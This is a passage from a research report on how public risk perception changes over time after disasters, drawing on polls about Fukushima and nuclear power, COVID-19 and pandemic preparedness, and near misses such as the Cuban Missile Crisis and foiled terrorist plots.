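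The accident also seems to have made some Germans more cautious in general. The share classed as very risk-averse, based on their own ratings, rose by 1.7 percentage points from about 11%, a relative increase of around 15%. It did not detectably fall after the government announced the closure of German reactors, but the study does not follow it beyond 2011.

Environmental concern, by contrast, fell quickly. It dropped by 8 to 9 points after 30 May 2011, when the government announced that it would phase out nuclear power, and in 2012 it was no higher than before the accident. Goebel and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the announcement. People whose nearest reactor was one of the eight oldest, which the government had already shut down, were about twice as relieved as others. After Chernobyl, the same panel showed no such drop at the equivalent date, and environmental concern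 was still 4 to 10 points higher in 1987–1989.

There are reasons to doubt how much the announcement reduced concern. Concern had started to decline about six weeks after the accident, well before 30 May, and news coverage was shrinking too. Chernobyl is also an imperfect comparison because it dropped radioactive fallout on Germany, which could have kept concern high. In Switzerland, environmental concern stayed elevated until the end of 2011 despite the country's decision to phase out nuclear power. But if Goebel and colleagues are right, their result fits Slovic's idea that concern lasts until people get a convincing answer to the question an accident has raised.

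Most Germans already wanted to give up nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. In polls that Goebel and colleagues cite, 62% favoured a complete phase-out in August 2010 and 71% did three days after the accident.

### Distance, reactors or national debate?

The widest comparison comes from a WIN-Gallup poll conducted in 47 countries between 21 March and 10 April 2011. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed responses from 23,331 people in 41 of those countries, not including Japan. Support for nuclear energy fell from 51% before the accident to 46.5% after it. National results ranged from almost no change in Spain to drops of 14 points in China and 19 in Iraq.

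The "before" figure comes from memory. Interviewers asked people for their current view, then whether they had heard about the earthquake and the nuclear accident, and then what they had thought beforehand. Latré and colleagues suspect that this made people exaggerate how much their views had changed. The Dutch panel after Chernobyl had already shown that people's reports of changes in their own views are unreliable.

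Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from this poll. Kim and colleagues (2013) found that support fell more in countries further from Fukushima, and slightly less in countries that got more of their electricity from nuclear power. Latré and colleagues, whose model allowed for correlation between each person's two answers and among people in the same country, found larger drops closer to Japan. In their analysis, neither having reactors nor the share of electricity they supplied made a difference. Support did fall more in countries that were building new reactors, which Latré and colleagues took as a sign that nuclear power was already an active political issue there.

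Both positive results depend on a few countries. The effect of distance is no longer significant without China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam, and the effect of new construction disappears without China and Russia. China was both close to the accident and building reactors, so its data can't help separate the two explanations.

In *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018) compared polls taken before and after the accident, so they did not rely on people's memory of their earlier views. They estimated that the accident lowered the share in favour of nuclear power, among people who gave an opinion, by an average of about 9 percentage points across 23 countries, after adjusting for other differences. They suspect that people overstate how much their views changed when asked afterwards, but the WIN-Gallup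 poll, which asked people afterwards, found a smaller fall of 4.5 points. The countries and questions differ, so the direction of the memory bias remains uncertain.

Distance had no reliable effect in their data. They argue that countries interpret a foreign accident through their own history with nuclear power, and their best evidence is that the countries that reacted most to Chernobyl also reacted most to Fukushima (a correlation of 0.84). Italy had the largest drop in acceptance both times. But the correlation covers only 11 countries, and another part of their account depends on which countries are included. Across 31 countries, those where acceptance had been growing before 2011 tended to have slightly smaller drops, but in two smaller groups of countries they had larger ones.

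A country's political history probably predicts its reaction better than its distance from the accident does, but nobody has shown this with enough countries to be confident. Chernobyl was clearly a bigger shock worldwide than Fukushima. By Bauer and colleagues' measure, the median country's acceptance of nuclear power fell by 33 points after Chernobyl, 17 after Fukushima and 11 after Three Mile Island, although each figure covers a different set of countries.

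### Japan: less anxiety, but little more support

Before the accident, Japan's 54 reactors supplied about 30% of its electricity. All of them shut down afterwards for safety inspections and upgrades. Since 2013, the newspaper Asahi Shimbun has asked people whether they want idle reactors to restart.

| Asahi poll | For restarts | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 28% | 50–60% |
| 2014–2021 | About 30% | 50–60% |
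| 2022 | 38% | 47% |
| February 2023 | 51% | 42% |
| 2024 | 50% | 35% |
| February 2026 | 51% | 35% |

The figures up to 2023 come mostly from World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*, and the 2024 figures come directly from The Asahi Shimbun. The support figures for 2013 and 2026 come from *As Fukushima memories fade, Japan embraces a nuclear-powered future* (Katsumura, Geddie and colleagues, 2026), and the latest opposition figure comes from Sputnik's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026). No baseline exists from before the accident because a question about restarts would have made no sense then.

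Measured support varies widely between pollsters. In December 2025, 44.7% favoured restarts in a Jiji Press poll (*Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants*, 2025), but 64.4% did in a poll by the Sankei newspaper and Fuji News Network (Asia Economy, *64.4% of Japanese Support Nuclear Plant Restart*). Changes within one pollster's series are more informative. Jiji's figure had been 48.4% in July 2022, and neither Jiji's polls nor Asahi's show support growing after early 2023. Opposition kept falling in the Asahi polls, however, as more people became undecided.

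Personal anxiety followed a different course. Nuclear accidents rose from 19th place among 51 hazards in a 2008 national survey to second in 2012, according to *Risk Perception and Anxiety Regarding Radiation*. *Attitudes toward possible food radiation contamination following the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Kusumi, Miura and colleagues, 2023) reports the longest record of what happened next, from a panel surveyed ten times between September 2011 and early 2020. The panel began with 1,752 married people from the disaster area, greater Tokyo and the Kansai region around Osaka.

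Among the 423 people who answered both the first and last surveys, average anxiety about radioactive contamination fell from 3.63 to 2.96 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. An earlier analysis of the first four surveys found no decline in the first three years. Hardly anyone could have been anxious about this contamination before it happened, so the natural baseline is 1, the bottom of the scale. If we assume that baseline, excess anxiety shrank by only a quarter in eight and a half years. If all of the excess were temporary, its half-life would be about 20 years.

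Avoidance of food from the affected areas changed even less, from 2.83 to 2.70. That average combines two questions, and the shift was clearer on one of them, where the share who did not want food from contaminated areas, even when its radiation was below the safety limit, fell from 35% to 19%. Many of the others gave a neutral answer. People in Kansai, more than 500 kilometres from the plant, tended to avoid the food more than people in the disaster area did.

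Two weaknesses in the panel could affect these results. Three-quarters of the original members had dropped out by the end, although those who stayed had started with similar levels of anxiety. Every survey after the first also took place around the anniversary of the accident, when television showed many programmes about it, so anxiety may have been lower during the rest of the year.

By early 2020, people were noticeably less anxious about radiation in their food, but support for restarting reactors was still about 30%. Someone who no longer worries about food can still think that reactors are a bad idea in a country with frequent earthquakes.

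### Why did support for restarts recover?

The headline of Katsumura and colleagues' article attributes the rise in support to forgetting. The food panel provides some evidence for this, as the share who never talked with their partner about the nuclear disaster or radiation rose from 17% to 67% in greater Tokyo and from 13% to 56% in the disaster area. But gradual forgetting should have raised support gradually, and support in the Asahi series was almost flat for eight years before it jumped. At most, fading memories made people more willing to change their minds when they had another reason to.

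Energy prices fit the timing better. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, fuel became more expensive, and a year later 81% of Asahi's respondents said that rising energy costs had made their daily lives harder. Support for restarts had risen by 13 points since the previous poll. Support for building new reactors, which is usually less popular, also rose quickly, from 34% in an Asahi poll of August 2022 (Jeong, *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'*) to 45% the following February. The Swiss finding that perceived benefits changed people's minds makes this explanation more plausible.

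The invasion can't easily explain the first part of the rise, though. Support had already reached 38% in the 2022 poll, and if Asahi also ran that poll in mid-February, it came before the invasion. Energy prices had begun to climb in 2021, which may explain the early increase. The published results don't show whether the people who felt the burden most were the ones who changed their minds.

Generational turnover has probably been a minor factor so far. In February 2026, 66% of people aged 18 to 29 supported restarts, and the youngest of them were small children in 2011. If 15% of adults were replaced between 2013 and 2023, and the newcomers supported restarts at that rate while the people they replaced did so at the 2013 average of 28%, support would have risen by about 6 points (0.15 × (66 − 28)), a quarter of the actual increase of 23. Turnover is also much too slow to produce a rise of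 13 points in one year. It could matter more over the next few decades if today's young adults keep their views.

New safety rules could also have reassured people. Every reactor had to undergo inspections and upgrades before restarting, according to the US government's energy statistics agency (EIA, 2026). But the stricter standards took effect in 2013, and support did not change for years afterwards. People may have waited to see whether restarted reactors ran safely. Trust in official information was recovering only slowly. In the food panel, the government's credibility on radiation rose from 2.24 to 2.61 out of 5 and was still below the midpoint in 2020.

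Recent events may test that trust. Fifteen reactors had restarted by October 2026, including one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, owned by the company that ran Fukushima (*Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026*, 2026). In September, Chubu Electric withdrew its applications to restart two reactors at the Hamaoka plant after an inquiry by outside lawyers (*Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*, Japan Today). If support depends on confidence in the rules, it could drop in the next Asahi poll.

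### The United States

Fukushima may have done little to reduce American support for nuclear energy. In Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*, 62% favoured nuclear energy in 2010, the year before the accident, and 61% did in 2025. Supporters still outnumbered opponents in every Gallup poll through 2015, and the only majority against nuclear energy came in 2016, five years after the accident. The similar figures for 2010 and 2025 are therefore not enough to show that support fell because of Fukushima and then recovered.

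Gallup links the 2016 low in support for nuclear power to cheap petrol, which gave Americans little reason to want new energy sources, and suggests that high inflation since 2021 may have helped support recover. Party politics also plays a part. Between 2023 and 2025, support rose by 12 points among Republicans and 8 among independents, while fewer than half of Democrats were in favour. Someone who saw only the polls from 2010, 2016 and 2025 could mistake these changes for a delayed reaction to Fukushima followed by a slow return to normal.

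## Did COVID-19 leave lasting support for pandemic preparedness?

Americans' worry about catching COVID-19 fell by more than half between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, they were no more likely to call infectious disease a major threat to the country than during the Ebola outbreak of 2014. Yet most still expect another pandemic, and about half want the country to do more to prepare for one. Polls tracking support for pandemic preparedness don't seem to go back further than 2020, so it is hard to say how much of that support COVID-19 created.

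### Worry about catching COVID-19

The six surveys by Johnson and colleagues cover the first 14 months of the pandemic. Perceived risk generally rose, but how much it rose depended on the question.

| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | February 2020 | April–May 2020 | January–February 2021 | March–April 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk to the United States | 3.71 | 4.82 | 4.89 | 4.68 |
| Risk to the world | 4.30 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.78 |
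| Concern that it will spread to where they live | 2.89 | 3.86 | 4.05 | 3.67 |
| Dread | 2.64 | 3.16 | 3.25 | 3.09 |

Most of the increase came in the first two months. Between the second survey and the last, the US death toll rose almost tenfold, yet the average rating of the risk to the country fell slightly. That may be reasonable, because a death toll counts past harm and vaccination had begun by the last survey. The panel was half Democrats and only 15% Republicans, so its averages are probably higher than the national ones.

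Since 2020, Gallup has asked Americans how worried they are about catching COVID-19. The table combines several of its reports, including *U.S. COVID Cases Are Rising Again, but Worries Are Not* (2022) and *Most Now Say Pandemic Is Over, but Normalcy Remains Elusive*.

| Date | Very or somewhat worried about catching COVID-19 |
| --- | --- |
| April–November 2020 (average) | 53% |
| June 2021 | 17% |
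| January 2022 | 50% |
| April 2022 | 31% |
| February 2023 | 25% |
| May–June 2023 | 18% |
| February 2025 | 21% |

Worry fell to 17% once most adults had been vaccinated, then returned almost to its 2020 level when the omicron variant spread, so a decay curve can't describe these figures. The baseline is zero because the disease was new. In 2025 worry was still at two-fifths of its 2020 average, though only 3% were very worried. The virus was still circulating, so some of that worry was a response to a current danger rather than a memory of a past one.

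Other measures fell further. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on COVID-19 risk and the country’s response to health emergencies* (2025) reports that the share of Americans who considered the virus a major threat to the population's health fell from 67% in July 2020 to about 20% in 2024. The share who wore a mask in shops all or most of the time fell from 88% about a year into the pandemic to 4%. BenefitsPRO's *COVID remains top health care issue for many Americans* (2021) reports that the share who named COVID-19 as the country's top health problem fell from 69% in November 2020 to 45% a year later, while the pandemic was still severe.

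### Concern about the next pandemic

People who no longer worry about COVID-19 may still worry about the next new disease. In February 2025, 21% of Americans were worried about catching COVID-19, but 58% told Gallup they were worried there would be another global pandemic in their lifetime. Two months later, 70% told YouGov that a widespread outbreak of a new infectious disease was likely in the United States within ten years. In Research!America's *How concerned are you that there will be another pandemic* (2026), 72% were very or somewhat concerned. None of these questions has a baseline from before 2020.

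Pew asked Americans both before and after the pandemic began whether the spread of infectious diseases is a major threat to the country. In March 2020, 79% said it was, 27 points more than in 2014 (Poushter and Fagan, 2020, *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat*). Pew's later trend puts the 2020 figure at 76%, probably because it uses online instead of telephone interviews. The share was 57% in March 2022, according to TechNewsLit. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of global threats differ by party, age* reports that it had dropped another 7 points by March 2025, which puts it at about 50%.

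These figures fit a complete fade. If online interviews would also have given a result 3 points lower in 2014, the baseline is 49%, and excess concern was 27 points in 2020, 8 in 2022 and 1 in 2025. The half-life over the first two years is

2 × ln 2 / ln(27/8) ≈ 1.1 years.

At that rate, 1.3 points should have remained in 2025, very close to the actual figure.

The 2014 poll is a weak baseline because pollsters conducted it during West Africa's Ebola outbreak, when concern about disease was presumably higher than usual. If 40% would have called disease a major threat in a quiet year, concern was 36 points above normal in 2020 and still 10 points above it in 2025. The polls therefore show that concern fell back to its level during an earlier scare, but it may have leveled off above normal.

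Concern has also fallen in other rich countries. The share of people calling infectious disease a major threat fell after 2022 in nearly all the high-income countries surveyed, according to Pew Research Center's *Spread of infectious diseases as a threat* (2025). In Germany, it was 55% in 2020, 49% in 2022 and 28% in 2025. The median in 2025 was 85% across nine middle-income countries, compared with 53% across 16 high-income ones. Without earlier surveys, nobody can tell whether COVID-19 explains that difference or whether people in poorer countries worried more about infectious disease before the pandemic too.

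### Support for preparing

In March 2025, four years after the worst of the pandemic, 50% of Americans said in a YouGov poll that the country should do more to prepare for future pandemics, up from 35% in June 2024. Another 23% thought it was doing about the right amount, and only 4% wanted it to do less.

A likely reason is the change of president in January 2025. In a poll, the health research organisation KFF (2026) asked whether the government was more or less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020.

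| "Less prepared" than in 2020 | January 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 27% | 67% |
| Independents | 23% | 41% |
| Republicans | 27% | 14% |
| All adults | 26% | 40% |

The parties agreed just before President Trump took office, and 18 months later they were 53 points apart. Some of the Democrats' loss of confidence may be a response to the administration's cuts to public health programmes and foreign aid, but Republicans became more confident after the same cuts. As with confidence in protection from terrorism, people seem to be judging the president as well as the preparations.

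The most detailed poll on spending is PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network's *National Poll on American Attitudes Toward U.S. Government Investments in Pandemic Preparedness* (2023). Both organisations campaign for more preparedness. YouGov questioned 2,000 Americans for them in January 2023, and 66% supported federal spending on preparedness. Support fell to 50% when the question described an increase in line with the Biden administration's request, and 46% supported spending on preparedness in other countries.

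The poll also asked how much people would personally pay each year for an effective system to stop pandemics. The median answer was $25, and more than a third of the answers counted were zero. Multiplying the median by 144 million taxpayers gives a national total of $3.6 billion. The two organisations instead highlight a total of up to $83.5 billion, based on the average answer of $580, which was raised by a few very large answers. Even the median may be too high, because people were naming a voluntary amount that nobody would collect.

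PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network conclude that personal loss is driving support for preparedness. Their statistical model only partly supports this. People who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 had about 1.3 times the odds of supporting federal funding, and those whose mental health had worsened had twice the odds. But people who had been ill had about half the odds of others, and economic stress was also associated with lower support. Being a Democrat had by far the largest association, at almost four times the odds. Perhaps some people who recovered from the disease found it less frightening than they had expected, which would fit Kasperson and colleagues' point that experience can reassure people.

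Support for research looks steadier, although the series is short. In Research!America's *How important is it for the federal government to fund research*, 65% of respondents called federal research on infectious diseases very important in 2025, and 64% did in 2026.

### Why a long disaster is different

A pandemic goes on for years, and people's reactions change while the danger is still present. Concern therefore lacks the clear peak it has after an earthquake, which is over before most people hear about it.

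One such change is habituation, a weaker response to a danger that has become familiar. In April 2022, American cases were rising steadily, but only 31% of Americans worried about catching COVID-19, slightly fewer than two months earlier, when cases had been falling fast. Johnson and colleagues cite similar evidence from an epidemic of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in French Guiana. People there began to rate their own risk of infection lower before case numbers had started to fall, except for those who had begun protecting themselves.

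Habituation doesn't explain everything, though. Johnson and colleagues reasoned that if habituation were the main process, people's ratings would become more alike over time, but the spread of ratings in their panel did not shrink. Vaccines and earlier infections had also made a typical case less dangerous by 2022, so a rise in cases gave people less reason to worry than in 2020.

People can also tire of precautions while still fearing the disease, a pattern usually called pandemic fatigue. In January 2022, 50% of Americans worried about infection, almost as high a share as in 2020, but only 61% regularly wore masks in shops, compared with 88% about a year into the pandemic. The slight decline in worry can't explain that drop on its own. Fatigue might, but so might the end of many local mask requirements or a belief that vaccination had made masks unnecessary.

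The protective measures against COVID-19 did harm, which flood insurance and vaccine stockpiles rarely do. In YouGov's 2025 poll, half of Americans said the pandemic had kept them from important life events, and half of adults under 30 reported disruption to their education. Many people therefore remember both the disease and the restrictions as disasters. Pew found in 2024 that 38% thought there should have been fewer restrictions in their area, 18% thought there should have been more, and 44% thought the level had been about right. People who wanted fewer restrictions may conclude that the government should have less power in the next pandemic.

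Views of COVID-19 also divided along party lines during the pandemic. In March 2020, Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to call infectious disease a major threat, as they largely had been in 2014 and 2016. By July, 85% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans considered COVID-19 a major threat to public health. Chicago Council data in the Lowy Institute's *Americans identification of critical threats* show the same 39-point gap, with 87% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans calling the pandemic a critical threat.

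Pew Research Center describes the gap as much less dramatic in 2024, when 29% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans saw a major threat. In relative terms the gap had grown, because Democrats went from 1.8 times as likely as Republicans to see a major threat to 2.2 times as likely. The parties also came to differ on infectious disease in general. In March 2025, the share calling infectious disease of any kind a major threat was 26 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. This partisan division is the clearest lasting change in these polls, and it isn't visible in the national average.

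### The backlash

After COVID-19, many American states took away public health powers, whereas after September 11 Congress gave the government new powers that outlasted public support for them. Stanford Health Policy's *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024) describes research led by the legal scholar Michelle Mello. State legislatures adopted 191 bills on public health authority between January 2021 and May 2022, and all but 17 of them limited it.

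Mello and colleagues then examined 65 laws from 24 states with restrictions that would apply beyond COVID-19:

- Eleven states limited officials' ability to restrict religious gatherings.
- Seven limited their ability to close businesses.
- Five prohibited mask mandates.
- Four introduced new bans on requiring vaccines or proof of vaccination.

Other counts are higher because their definitions are broader. According to a Kaiser Health News analysis summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *At least 26 states have limited public health powers during pandemic*, at least 17 states had banned COVID-19 vaccine mandates or passports, or made it easier to avoid vaccination requirements.

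Experts disagree about how harmful the changes are. In BTPM NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026), the public health lawyer Lawrence Gostin says the country is now much less able to handle a health emergency. At least 15 laws in 11 states restrict emergency declarations, which health departments need to bring in staff and bypass ordinary rules. James Hodge, another specialist in public health law, defends some of the changes as making officials accountable for very restrictive measures. Mello and colleagues also think some procedural checks could help, such as requiring officials to explain their orders. They object mainly to laws that rule out a measure entirely, because nobody knows what the next disease will require.

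These laws limit health powers more than national opinion would suggest. YouGov found that 58% of Americans would favour requiring masks in another serious pandemic, and 55% would favour remote schooling, up from 46% in August 2022. Regret about past restrictions may also be easing, as the share who thought closing schools had been the right decision rose from 51% to 60% between March 2024 and March 2025. But only 33% of Republicans would favour a mask requirement, and many of the states that limited health powers vote Republican, so their laws may well reflect local opinion.

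Similarly, more people support developing vaccines than requiring them. In YouGov's April 2025 poll, 78% said vaccine development should be the government's top priority in a new pandemic, or one of several. In the March poll, 43% would favour requiring vaccination. Party differences are large even for voluntary vaccination. Gallup found in February 2025 that 66% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans had recently been vaccinated against COVID-19. More Republicans, 38%, had received a flu vaccine, which suggests that part of their reluctance is specific to COVID-19.

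Trust in health officials fell early and did not recover. In March 2020, 79% of Americans told Pew that officials such as those at the CDC were doing an excellent or good job. That share dropped to 54% by September 2022 and was 56% in 2024. The March 2020 figure is a poor baseline because the public was initially rallying behind authorities.

More recent declines in trust probably have other causes. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026) reports that trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* reports that trust in federal advice on those vaccines fell from 71% in June 2025 to 60% in March 2026. Both declines followed changes in the leadership of federal health agencies. COVID-19 may have contributed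 indirectly, since some critics of the pandemic response now run health departments. The Harvard poll still found strong support in both parties for requiring childhood vaccines.

### Panic and neglect

Public health specialists often say that governments respond to pandemics in a cycle of "panic and neglect", spending heavily during an outbreak and losing interest afterwards. American funding largely fits this pattern, because most of the money for health departments came through temporary supplements. So does the response to Ebola in 2026. The United States had cut foreign aid and dissolved its main aid agency, then offered $270 million in direct funding after an outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

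However, the state laws, such as bans on mask mandates, reflect a different view of what went wrong in the pandemic rather than neglect or forgetting. The same is true of the American withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO). President Trump announced it in January 2025 and blamed the organisation's "mishandling of the COVID-19 pandemic", as Rogers (2025) reports.

International negotiations don't fit the phrase well either. On 20 May 2025, the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. If American concern about infectious disease has a half-life of 1.1 years, about 96% of the temporary increase had disappeared by then. Governments can evidently keep working on a treaty after public alarm has faded, at least once the negotiations have a staff and a timetable.

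The agreement is still not in force, because countries can't sign it until they settle an annex on sharing germs that could cause a pandemic. Under the proposed system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from these germs in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. A country that finds a new virus has little reason to share it if richer countries will buy up the vaccine, but manufacturers are reluctant to promise doses in advance.

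Countries missed the annex's first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. On 1 May, WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time, and the Assembly extended the talks by up to a year. A round in September ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that negotiators were still discussing which germs the system should cover, what countries must do when they detect one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, but one of the agreement's architects disagreed in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

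The next round, two weeks of talks in November, went better. The Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes said negotiators had made considerable progress on both access to germs and the sharing of benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that countries now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly. Even if they succeed, they will have taken more than seven years from the start of the pandemic to agree the full text, and national governments will still have to ratify it.

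### Concern about other catastrophes

There is little evidence that COVID-19 made people take catastrophes in general more seriously, though a pandemic might do so by showing that experts' warnings can come true. No study seems to have measured concern about human extinction in the same people, or with the same question, before and after the pandemic.

The nearest evidence comes from a Pew survey that was under way in March 2020 when President Trump declared a national emergency. Among people interviewed before 13 March, 73% called infectious disease a major threat and 48% said the same of the global economy. Among those interviewed from that date on, 84% and 60% did. Concern about global poverty also rose. But businesses were closing and share prices were collapsing, so people had direct reasons to fear for the economy. As with any survey interrupted by an event, the people interviewed before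 and after may also have differed in other ways.

Over the following years, concern about other dangers mostly declined. The share of Americans who called terrorism a major threat fell from 70% in 2020 to 61% in 2025, and the share who said the same of climate change fell from 60% to 51%. Party politics and new interview methods could also have lowered these figures, so the declines don't show that the pandemic made people complacent. The better-designed studies of climate change, by Sisco and colleagues and by Evensen and colleagues, found little or no change in concern.

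## Do near misses raise concern or lower it?

People can take a near miss as a warning or as good news. When a hurricane turns away from a city at the last moment, one resident may think the city was almost destroyed, and another that it has survived again. Americans split in much the same way over Three Mile Island. In experiments, hearing about a near miss usually makes people less careful, unless something reminds them of the harm it could have done. In polls around real near misses, fear has changed little or fallen, although one failed bombing seems to have raised demand for tougher security for several months.

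### Hurricanes that missed

Most of the experiments come from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University and their colleagues. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked people to decide whether to buy flood insurance. Those who knew of earlier near misses were less likely to buy it. The sample was small, about 100 people according to ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). But Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that the effect appeared among professional risk experts as well as the general public.

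In a second experiment, people decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. Information about past near misses still strongly affected people's decisions. This result is more informative than the first, because someone who knows the chance of damage from the current storm has little reason to care how earlier storms turned out.

Whether a near miss raises or lowers concern depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimated later dangers and took more risks if they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern was the same for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and, for a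 company, drilling for oil in deep water.

The researchers call a near miss resilient if it suggests that the system can cope, and vulnerable if it suggests that the system nearly failed. The facts often fit both descriptions. In *Close encounters*, Dillon gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where the trees happen to stand. The owner could conclude that the house is well protected or that only a few trees saved it.

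Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, repeated the hurricane experiment with a comparison group that heard about no near miss. People who heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either this group or people who heard about a near miss with obvious signs of harm. So a reminder of harm can cancel the reassurance, but it is less clear whether it makes people more careful than they would have been without any near miss. Harmless near misses seemed to reduce protection by making people more optimistic in general, while their appetite for risk stayed the same. Dillon thinks near misses change how dangerous a hazard feels rather than how likely people think it is.

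Some people may be more likely than others to see near misses as warnings. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures this tendency, tested on 298 people online.

The main weaknesses of these experiments are that related teams ran nearly all of them and that participants made only hypothetical decisions. Real insurance purchases sometimes rise after a near miss, as they did in Gallagher's study among communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. That fits the idea of a vulnerable near miss, since viewers could see the damage they had escaped.

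### When is reassurance reasonable?

Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. The yearly chance of a disaster is the chance that a threat arrives multiplied by the chance that it then does serious harm. A near miss is evidence that threats arrive, which should raise the first estimate, but it may also be evidence that the defences work, which should lower the second.

Suppose a resident thinks a storm threatens the town in one year out of ten and half of those storms would flood it, so the yearly chance of a flood is 5%. Then a storm arrives and the town stays dry. The table uses the learning formula from earlier in the report and treats the resident's belief about flooding as weak, as if it came from only two past storms, one of which flooded the town.

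| Situation | Chance of a threat | Chance that a threat does harm | Yearly chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the storm | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| After it, with 10 years of storm records | 18.2% | 33.3% | 6.1% |
| After it, with 100 years of storm records | 10.9% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
| After it, with 100 years of records, if the town escaped by pure luck | 10.9% | 50% | 5.4% |

A near miss should therefore alarm people most when the hazard is new and nobody knows how often it will threaten them. A near miss with a familiar hazard can reasonably reassure them, but only if their defences prevented the disaster. Dillon and colleagues define a near miss as an escape through good fortune, so they regard the reassurance as an error.

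### The Cuban Missile Crisis

The Cuban Missile Crisis, the most dangerous near miss on record, seems to have left Americans less afraid of nuclear war. In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island to force the Soviet Union to withdraw them. The two countries reached a settlement within days, and President Kennedy ended the blockade in November after checking that the Soviet Union had complied. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) collects polls from before, during and after the crisis.

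| Gallup question | Before | Soon after | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuba is the country's most important problem | 2% (August 1962) | 31% (November 1962) | 3% (September 1963) |
| A world war is likely within five years | 53% (September 1961) | 24% (April 1963) | 34% (June 1965) |
| A peaceful settlement with Russia is possible | 53% (January 1962) | 61% (December 1962) | 44% (August 1963) |
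| Approve of President Kennedy | 61% (October 1962) | 76% (December 1962) | 61% (June 1963) |

Attention to Cuba faded unevenly. More than 20% of respondents still named it in March 1963, but hardly anyone did six months later. Optimism about a settlement with Russia also faded, and by August 1963 it was lower than before the crisis.

Smith concludes that the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis lowered fear of nuclear war. Americans did see it as a victory, which is a resilient reading. But the 53% who expected war in September 1961 answered during a confrontation over Berlin, a few weeks after the Wall went up. The share who saw "much danger" of world war had already dropped from 49% in mid-1961 to 37% in June 1962, four months before the missile crisis. Some of the decline that Smith attributes to the crisis probably happened earlier.

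No national poll measured fear in the worst week of the Cuban missile crisis. *In the Shadows of the Bomb* (Caplovitz, 1963) describes the nearest substitute, a panel survey in two Illinois towns. Interviewers questioned residents in March 1962 and went back to 547 of them between 27 October and 4 November. The share who had worried about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week rose from 28% to 65%, but headaches, nervousness and other physical signs of anxiety barely changed. Many people answered after the settlement on 28 October, when the danger had passed, and 45% said the Cuban situation had made war less likely, while 28% said it had made war more likely.

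Everyday worries fell at the same time. The share of people who had worried about money dropped from 88% to 75%, and about their health from 68% to 52%. Caplovitz suggests that the crisis distracted people from their own problems, which would support the idea of a finite pool of worry. But seven months had passed, and people may also report fewer problems when they answer the same questions again.

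Only 4% of the Illinois residents did anything related to safety or survival because of the crisis. In a national survey in January 1963, people chose the most and least important of eight issues. Fallout shelters came last, with 2% calling them the most important and 41% the least. Governments reacted more strongly than the public. During 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground.

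### Foiled terrorist plots

Foiled plots after September 11 caused brief rises in worry at most. Pew Research Center's *Despite Years of Terror Scares, Public's Concerns Remain Fairly Steady* reports that the share of Americans who were very worried about another attack rose from 20% to 32% in June 2002, after the arrest of a man accused of planning a radioactive "dirty bomb". By August it had fallen to 16%. In August 2006, British police broke up a plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic while a Pew survey was under way. Among people interviewed before the news, 17% were very worried, compared with 25% of those interviewed afterwards. Slightly more Americans followed the plot very closely (54%) than had followed a real attack abroad, the 2005 London bombings, that closely (48%).

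The best-documented case is from Christmas Day 2009, when a passenger tried and failed to bring down an airliner bound for Detroit with explosives hidden under his clothes.

| Measure | November or December 2009 | January 2010 | October 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried about becoming a victim of terrorism (Gallup) | 39% | 42% | |
| Anti-terrorism policies have not gone far enough to protect the country (Pew) | 40% | 58% | 47% |
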